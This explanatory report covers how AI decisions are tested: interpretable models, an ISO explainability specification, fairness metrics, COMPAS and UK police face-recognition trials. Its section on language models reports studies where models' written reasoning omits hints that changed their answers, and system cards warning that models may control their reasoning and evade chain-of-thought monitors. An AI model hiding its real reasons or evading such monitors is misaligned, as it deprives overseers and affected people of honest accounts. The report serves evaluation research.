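Compared with people who just passed, her main problem is her payment history, where she is 15 points behind. Compared with all applicants, it is her income, where she is 25 points behind. Both statements are true, but the first is probably more useful if she wants to qualify next time, because it shows what separates her from people the lender accepted. As with a pass mark, the lender should choose the comparison before seeing which reason it produces.

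### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that always matched a black box would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. She also argued that complex models often have little or no advantage in accuracy on well-prepared tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records or loan data.

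Interpretable models include short decision trees, scorecards that add up points, and additive models, which add up the values from one curve per feature. In an additive model, a loan officer can read from the income curve exactly how much a lower income would raise the predicted risk, without separate software to estimate it.

The usual answer is that complex models are more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer recently compared simple and complex models, although they weren't testing Rudin's argument. Averaged over their classification datasets, the black-box models had an AUC of 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a simple linear model 0.883. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the additive model would misrank about 17 more than the black boxes. That supports Rudin for many uses, but a large lender might consider the difference worth a lot of money, and the gap can be much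 wider on individual datasets than on average. A bank can settle the question for its own loans by training both kinds of model and testing them on the same data.

Her argument is harder to apply to photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Even a model with a simple structure can be hard to understand, such as an additive model with 300 curves. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing the models' mistakes. With an interpretable model, testers don't have to check whether the explanation is faithful, but they still have to check the model's accuracy and how it treats different groups.

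### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 settles

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). The audience is part of the definition, so an explanation that suits a developer may not suit a rejected applicant. The specification also sets out what developers, auditors, regulators and others may want from explanations, and classifies the methods for producing them.

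The document's stated scope is to describe methods and guide people in choosing them, not to prescribe a particular test or pass mark. Two companies that follow it could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for a decision. According to its contents list, about 24 pages cover methods and about two cover evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations.

The vocabulary also allows for unfaithful explanations. A March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is enough to support the decision but may have played no part in it. Either can count as an explanation. The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. If every applicant from one postcode had a low income, an explanation based on income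 could match all of a model's decisions there even though the model used only the postcode.

ISO/IEC say the specification is meant to help organisations comply with regulations, but following it doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that documents from the committee responsible for the specification give no presumption of conformity, because a document must be cited in the EU's Official Journal to do so.

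## Testing whether a language model reports its real reasons

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, without separate software such as SHAP. Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and any chatbot will give reasons afterwards if a user asks. A bank could ask a chatbot to assess a loan application and get a sensible paragraph about income and debts, even if the chatbot based its answer on the applicant's name. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, that paragraph would be a justification but not a rationale.

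Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, report that GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. The explanation was plausible, but GPT-4 then contradicted it by saying that pork belly would not be hard to find there. In their wider tests, explanations that people found more plausible did not predict the model's other answers any better. Reasons written before the answer were not much better predictors than reasons written after it.

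### The hint test

Testers don't know a model's real reasons, but they can add one to the prompt and check whether it appears in the explanation. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added a biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that it changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

The usual version has four steps:

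1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those have written reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switched cases that acknowledge the hint / all switched cases

If 100 of 500 answers switch to the hinted one and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 40 of those 100, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. In the other 60, the reasoning leaves out the hint, which apparently changed the answer.

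In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint on questions from two academic exam sets, MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, it acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

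Young then used 498 questions to run a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the reasoning, and so did a second system, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Content of the hint | Switched answers | Rate according to Claude | Rate according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
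| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Somebody obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

By Claude's grading, the models ranged from 40% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size explained little of the difference. These figures are for the reasoning, which many products hide or shorten. In a cruder keyword count, about 88% of reasoning traces but only 29% of final answers referred to the hint. The prompt asked only for one option, so brevity is a simpler explanation for this gap than Young's, which is that models suppress the acknowledgement. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

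### Why the rates are hard to compare

The two graders disagreed most about the professor's hint. In 883 cases, the keyword system accepted reasoning that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, explains that a keyword search detects any mention of the professor, while Claude was told to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. For example, the reasoning might mention the professor's opinion, then work through the chemistry and present that as the reason for reaching the professor's answer.

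The choice of grader also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with 99% under the keyword system and seventh with 68% under Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95% under the keyword system and 75% under Claude. It scored 39% in Anthropic's study, which used less explicit hints and possibly an older version of the model. Young's study had no hand-labelled sample, so there is no way to tell which grader made fewer mistakes.

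A model's answer can vary when a tester repeats a question, so it may switch to the hinted answer by chance. The reasoning would then be right to leave the hint out, but the test would count it as unfaithful. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. The models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 attempts, or 3%. If chance produced 186 of the 650 switches under the earlier-conversation hint, and the reasoning in those cases didn't mention the hint, the corrected faithfulness rate would be about 50% instead of 36%. A tester can measure chance switches directly by asking each question several times without a hint.

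The acknowledgement rate also doesn't measure how often the hint changes a model's answer. Qwen3.5-27B switched its answer 1,308 times and, by Claude's grading, acknowledged the hint in 68% of those cases, leaving about 415 unacknowledged. Seed-1.6-Flash switched only 612 times but acknowledged the hint in 40% of cases, leaving about 369. The two models therefore had similar numbers of unacknowledged switches. Someone choosing between them would need both the acknowledgement rate and the switch rate.

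### Current models and their system cards

Newer models change their answers to match planted hints less often, which leaves testers with fewer cases to score. If only 10 answers in a test change and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in six, the 95% confidence interval for the acknowledgement rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this shortage of cases a "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

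Companies have since put more emphasis on monitorability, which is whether someone who reads the reasoning can detect bad behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on monitorability but none titled faithfulness. It describes the model's written reasoning as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is a narrow claim, because a model can do exactly what its reasoning says even if the reasoning omits the hint that led it to do so.

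The most recent cards are less reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, because it is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. This warning is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the models to try to evade them.

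### Predicting answers to changed questions

The other main approach tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next, and it doesn't involve tricking the model. Chen and colleagues adapted it to free-text explanations from the experiment that researchers use for attributions. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The tester asks the model about penguins and compares its answer with the reader's prediction.

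precision = predictions that match the model's answers / all predictions the explanation supports

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions. To check that the test could detect a bad explanation, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. But 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because a reader who saw only the model's first answer might also have predicted many of its other answers.

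Mayne and colleagues therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 83%, it removes 8 of the 25 percentage points of error, a gain of 32%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the reader.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model judged a case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. The gain from seeing the explanation was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. It averaged 43% on a diabetes dataset and 6% on the moral dilemmas.

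In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, contrary to that principle, so the men died in both versions.

In the study's most informative comparison, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements were almost as useful as the originals, even though the second model had no access to the first model's reasons.

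| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Any competent explanation of why a model might give that answer would therefore have produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Only the remaining two to four points suggest that a model reports something about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. Mayne and colleagues describe this difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, and it is statistically clear in all five model families. But a tester who reported a 35% gain as a measure of faithfulness would mostly be measuring how sensible the explanation was.

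A patient's record has a short list of obvious factors to mention, but the cause of a chatbot's behaviour in an ordinary conversation can be much harder to guess. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched realistic conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the first model's behaviour. They gave it three tools that read the first model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, but none improved the predictions. Training models to answer yes or no to whether an edit would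 change their own behaviour worked better, while training them to explain their behaviour gave mixed results.

### Whether an omitted hint matters

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from a low acknowledgement rate. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning often diverges from a model's real decision process, and criticises 16 of 42 medical AI papers for treating it as a way to interpret the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) provides evidence of this divergence without planted hints. It describes models that answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent argument each time.

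*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment with probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes' predictions of whether it would use a hint were as accurate as those of a language model that read the whole chain of thought. The chain of thought apparently added little predictive information.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones, since any short account leaves out some influences. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. A changed answer would suggest that the model had relied on the text. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a high of 72%, but almost never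 in some others.

The researchers also sampled reasoning repeatedly for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 mentioned him at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its attempts would reach about the same figure, and users normally read one attempt. When the hint was hidden in data or in a visual pattern, the smaller models rarely mentioned it however many attempts they had.

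For their best evidence, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that a model had written with the hint, but which didn't mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. If this raises the probability of the hinted answer from 10% to 35%, for example, the reasoning itself must have caused the increase, because the hint is gone. They found an effect of this kind for the professor hint in all of their main experiments. The reasoning therefore affected the answer and wasn't just added after the decision. It could still be misleading, since a one-sided argument for answer B will push a model towards B even if it doesn't reveal why the model wrote it.

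### Easy and hard hints

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a different criticism in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It points out that a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. If using the hint takes several steps, the model needs to write them out, so they should be visible in its reasoning text.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an invented email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a puzzle about a piece of pasta. METR measured how often a model could work out each clue without written reasoning, and counted a clue as needing reasoning if the model had at most a 1% chance of getting it right. It also replaced multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost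 certainly came from the clue.

In 21,272 attempts with clues that needed reasoning, METR found only three where the model might have hidden both the clue and the steps. The three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier test were all easy enough to use without reasoning. This difference in difficulty explains much of the conflict between the two sets of results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that the role of written reasoning depends on how difficult the task is.

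But METR also used a looser definition of faithfulness, accepting reasoning that showed every major step even if it gave a false source for the information. In one illustration, a model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream and then correctly performs the calculation from the clue. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues. Most attempts also used an unusual prompt designed to make the models follow the clues, which may have made them more likely to disclose that they had.

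The better definition depends on the reader. A safety team looking for signs of cheating can use the dream example because the suspicious calculation is visible, but a rejected loan applicant needs the true source. METR built a detector for the first purpose. It recognised 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. But if models cheated in 1% of 10,000 attempts, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 and also flag about 376 attempts without cheating, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

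### What a comparable test would have to fix

None of these tests has an agreed standard or pass mark. As with attributions, testers have no list of the real causes to score an explanation against. They instead measure something they can observe, such as a mention of a hint or a correct prediction, and these measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation. A fixed set of hints also goes out of date when models stop following them.

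A tester could check a narrower claim, such as "when a user's stated opinion changes the model's answer, the model mentions that influence in its reasoning at least 90% of the time". The tester would need to publish the questions and the exact wording of the hints, and state whether the hints point to right or wrong answers, because this can greatly affect the result. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The tester would also need to specify whether the grader reads the full reasoning, a summary or only the final answer.

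Testers need to set rules for the grader and measure its error rates. Zaman and Srivastava's grader agreed with their hand labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the reasoning that mentioned the hint, and most of the reasoning it flagged did not mention it. Their conclusions held when they repeated two of their tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint. A standard could require human labels for a sample of each kind of hint and results from at least two graders.

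Testers also need to run each test more than once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive, because both the answer and the explanation can vary. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. For a prediction test, the tester would have to use a fixed set of changed questions and predictors, and include explanations from an outside model for comparison.

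One pass mark wouldn't suit every use. A developer debugging a chatbot can run each question many times, so an acknowledgement rate of 90% may be enough. At the same rate, a bank that sends each rejected applicant a single explanation would leave out the real influence in one of every ten decisions where such an influence changed the outcome.

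## Comparing error rates between groups of people

A bank can give every rejected applicant its real reasons and still reject reliable women more often than reliable men. Testers look for such patterns with parity metrics. In the 100-loan example, the same predictions produced a gap between women and men of either 1 or 28 percentage points, depending on which rate the tester compared. The tester therefore has to decide which kind of unfair treatment to look for before choosing a metric.

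### What each parity metric detects

The formulas below use the counts of true and false positives (TP and FP) and true and false negatives (TN and FN) within one group.

| Metric | Rate to compare | What a gap reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | One group gets positive decisions less often, for whatever reason |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | The model misses more of one group's real positives, such as good job applicants |
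| False positive rate parity | FP / (FP + TN) | The model wrongly flags more of one group's real negatives, such as innocent people |
| Equalised odds | Both of the two rates above | Either of those two problems |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value: TP / (TP + FP) | A positive decision is less reliable for one group |
| Calibration within groups | Share of real positives among people with the same score | The same score means a higher risk in one group than in another |

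Testers report the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. The impact ratio, for example, expresses demographic parity as a ratio of the groups' rates of favourable decisions.

Demographic parity is easy to calculate because it doesn't require known outcomes, but an employer can satisfy it while selecting carelessly from one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 20 jobs. If the employer hires the ten best men and ten women at random, the hiring rates are equal. The true positive rate would be lower for women, because most of the well-qualified women would have missed out.

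### AI Verify's decision tree

AI Verify's toolkit offers ten parity metrics for classification models. Two compare how many people the model selects from each group. The other eight compare the true and false positive rates, the true and false negative rates, the positive and negative predictive values, the false discovery rate and the false omission rate (the share of negative decisions that are wrong). Each of these eight is 100% minus another, so they produce only four different gaps between groups.

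A decision tree helps the user choose a measure. The user first decides whether their concern is who gets selected or who suffers from mistakes. If it is mistakes, they then decide which mistake does more harm and among whom to count it. For example, a bank might refuse loans to people its model flags as future defaulters. If the worst mistake is refusing a reliable borrower, the bank can measure those refusals as a share of all reliable borrowers (the false positive rate) or of all refused applicants (the false discovery rate). Aequitas, a bias-testing toolkit from the University of Chicago, has a similar tree that branches on whether the decision punishes or helps people.

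A company using the tree has to state what it is worried about, which is better than picking a metric from a list. But if it follows only one branch, it doesn't see how its model does on the others, where the model can look unfair even if it looked fair on the first.

### How equal error rates produce unequal results

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose applicants from two groups of 100 people. Group A has 50 people who could do the job and group B has 20. The model has the same true and false positive rates for both groups.

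| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 40/45 = 89% | 16/24 = 67% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly. However, a third of the people it selects from group B can't do the job, compared with a ninth of those from group A, so managers may come to distrust recruits from group B. The impact ratio is 24/45, or 0.53, well below the 0.80 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb.

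If the employer selects only two unqualified people from group B instead of eight, the positive predictive value for that group rises to 89% and its false positive rate falls to 2.5%. An unqualified applicant from group A is then four times as likely to get a job as one from group B. If the employer instead selects 45 people from each group, at least 25 of those from group B must be unqualified, because only 20 qualified people from that group applied. The positive predictive value for group B then can't exceed 44%.

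### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, two sides of a public argument about COMPAS each relied on one of these metrics. American courts were using COMPAS, a commercial tool, to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In the ProPublica article *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared its scores with later criminal records for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years.

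| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disagreed about whether the tool was biased, though both had their arithmetic right. ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants, because those who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups.

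### The impossibility results

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why the two sides could both be right. For any yes/no predictor, the rates are connected by this formula, where p is prevalence, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the predictor produces no false positives or no true positives. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 1/8 × 0.8 = 10% for group A and, with the improved PPV, 1/4 × 1/8 × 0.8 = 2.5% for group B.

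The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from the different rates of reoffending. If white defendants had had the same PPV and TPR as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, and the gap would have been 17 percentage points instead of 21.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for real positives in both groups, and the same average score for real negatives. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or the predictions are perfect.

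The proof is short. Let y be the average score of the real positives and x that of the real negatives. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the prevalence p, so:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If the prevalence is 50%, x must equal 1 − y, and if it is 20%, x must equal a quarter of 1 − y. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 0 and y is 1, so the model must give every real positive a score of 1 and every real negative a score of 0.

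### Replies to the impossibility results

Both theorems concern exact equality, but few people would object to a gap of one percentage point. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that many models can satisfy several metrics at once if a small margin is acceptable. This helps when prevalence is similar across groups, but not for COMPAS, where a 17-point gap would have remained.

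Some philosophers deny that fairness requires equal error rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) imagines predicting coin tosses by people in two rooms. In the first room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. In the second, the figures are 60% and 40%. A predictor who knows each coin's true probability of landing heads predicts heads whenever it exceeds 50%. The false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%, even though the predictor knows the true probabilities and applies the same rule to everyone. Hedden argues that, of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups may be necessary for fairness.

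The coin example shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove unfair treatment. But a coin's probability is fixed, whereas a bank's estimate of a customer's risk depends on the information it collects. Its model may predict poorly for one group because the bank collected less useful information about them, and the bank could collect more. A test of calibration alone can also miss discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that a lender could score everyone by their neighbourhood's default rate and ignore their income. Those scores might be calibrated for every racial group, yet the lender would still refuse reliable people in poor neighbourhoods.

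*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to equalise error rates by using a different decision threshold for each group. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group, which may be illegal in lending or hiring.

No single metric suits every system. A sensible choice depends on who is harmed by each kind of error. For example, a person wrongly held in jail has a much stronger interest in the false positive rate than in the positive predictive value. Testers can make the conflict between metrics visible by publishing each group's prevalence, true positive rate and false positive rate, from which readers can calculate the rest.

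### The National Physical Laboratory's test of police face recognition

The decision threshold also affects whether a test finds bias. UK police use Cognitec's software to compare a suspect's photo with custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software carried out for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

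The test used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photos, split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photo of the volunteer. The software ranked that photo first in 3,510 of them, so how well it ranked the correct match barely differed between groups.

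A further 3,914 searches were for volunteers who were not in the database, so any match was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one person above the decision threshold. The people harmed are those in the database, who could become suspects because they resemble somebody else.

| Decision threshold | Correct matches found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
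|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.90, nobody was wrongly matched, so a tester could report equal false positive rates. But the software found 98% of the correct matches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers, so the groups differed in missed matches instead. At 0.80, the differences in false positives between white people and the other two groups were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. The laboratory ran its significance tests at this setting because the differences were visible there. At 0.85, they were too small to assess.

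The choice between a ratio and a difference also matters, because the two can move in opposite directions. As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the Black false positive rate drops from about 140 times the white rate to 4.4 times, while the difference grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. The ratio of 140 is also much less certain than the difference of 5 points. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, of 0.04 percentage points, as one would expect if only one white volunteer had any false matches. Another such volunteer could have roughly halved the ratio.

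The laboratory calculated how the results would change if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked false matches, while White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the false matches. The laboratory points out that the mix of searches can affect the outcome more than the algorithm does. That is true of the raw totals, but the algorithm still leaves Black women heavily overrepresented among the false matches.

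The test's exact rates are a poor guide to real police searches. The volunteers' photos were mostly clear, whereas footage from a shop camera is often blurred. The national database also holds about 19 million images, more than 100 times as many as in the test, so each search has more opportunities for a false match.

### Which setting the police used

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at "the operational setting" the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches. It doesn't name the setting, but it was presumably about 0.80 or lower, because the laboratory's figure at 0.85 was only 97.4%. At 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, Black people were wrongly matched at more than four times the rate for white people, so the Home Office understates the problem when it says that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

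Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias for over a year. They learned of it in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, but it reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to the council's documents. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

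The fall to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because the missing matches included both correct and incorrect ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. The loss could be much larger with poor photos, which tend to get lower scores. To measure it, the police would need to follow up a sample of the possible matches at each setting and count how many were correct.

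The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement algorithm, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Testers had found that the replacement could run without significant differences between groups.

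The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators didn't know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match. The Home Office has relied on such checks as its main safeguard, and the laboratory did not test them. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a seller of face-comparison software, the inspectors found that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026. If that is right, police were probably not using the stricter setting. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published shortly before the inspectors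 reported, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog.

### The Corsight test

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, and a false alert may lead an officer to stop the wrong person. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its use of the technology after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

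The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one such system on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The same 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras about ten times each. The laboratory considered the system equitable if differences between groups were not statistically significant or were too small to matter in practice. For the second criterion, it used police guidance that false alerts should generally affect fewer than one in 1,000 people.

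The laboratory found the system equitable at a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only seven false alerts, involving three volunteers, and the published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the alerts. No significance test could have detected a moderate bias with so few cases. If testers treat "not significant" as "equitable", a system is more likely to pass a smaller test.

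At a threshold of 50, the differences were significant, and the conclusion depended on the size of the watchlist. The laboratory used a list of 180,000 faces, far longer than police normally use, and assumed that a list one-tenth as long would produce one-tenth as many false alerts.

| Faces on the watchlist | False alert rate for Black women | Verdict at a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 (measured) | 2.67% | None given |
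| 18,000 (estimated) | 0.267%, or 1 in 375 | Not equitable |
| 1,800 (estimated) | 0.027%, or 1 in 3,700 | Equitable |

The algorithm favours the same groups in every row. A shorter watchlist harms fewer people, which is a good reason to use one, but the ratio between the groups stays the same. A claim that the software is "equitable" is therefore incomplete without the threshold and the length of the watchlist.

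Location affected the share of correct matches slightly more than the volunteers' ethnicity or sex did. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 93% of appearances at Piccadilly Circus but 84% on one day in Oxford Street. More of the Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day, so some of the differences in recognition rates between groups were due to location.

### How NIST measures demographic differences

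NIST, the US standards institute, continuously tests face recognition algorithms submitted by developers. It runs them on its own collections of photos and publishes the results in tables. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers one-to-one comparison, where the software decides whether two photos show the same person.

NIST avoids one of the difficulties in the UK tests by adjusting each algorithm's decision threshold so that its overall false match rate is three in 100,000 comparisons. It then calculates this rate for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Each pair of photos shows two different people of the same sex, age group and region, who are harder for the software to tell apart than a young woman and an old man.

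The tables summarise these rates in several ways. Suppose four groups have false match rates of 1%, 1%, 2% and 8%.

- The worst rate divided by the best is 8.
- The worst rate divided by the ordinary average is 8/3, or 2.7.
- The worst rate divided by the geometric mean is 4. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product, here 2%.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* says that ISO/IEC's standard 19795-10 requires the ratio to the geometric mean, along with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The ratio to the geometric mean is less sensitive to a single unusually low rate than the worst-to-best ratio is, but it can't be calculated when a group's rate is zero, as the white rate was at 0.85 in the UK test.

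False matches and missed matches tend to have different causes. NIST attributes many missed matches to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. An airport can fix those problems without changing the software. False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, partly because developers may have trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

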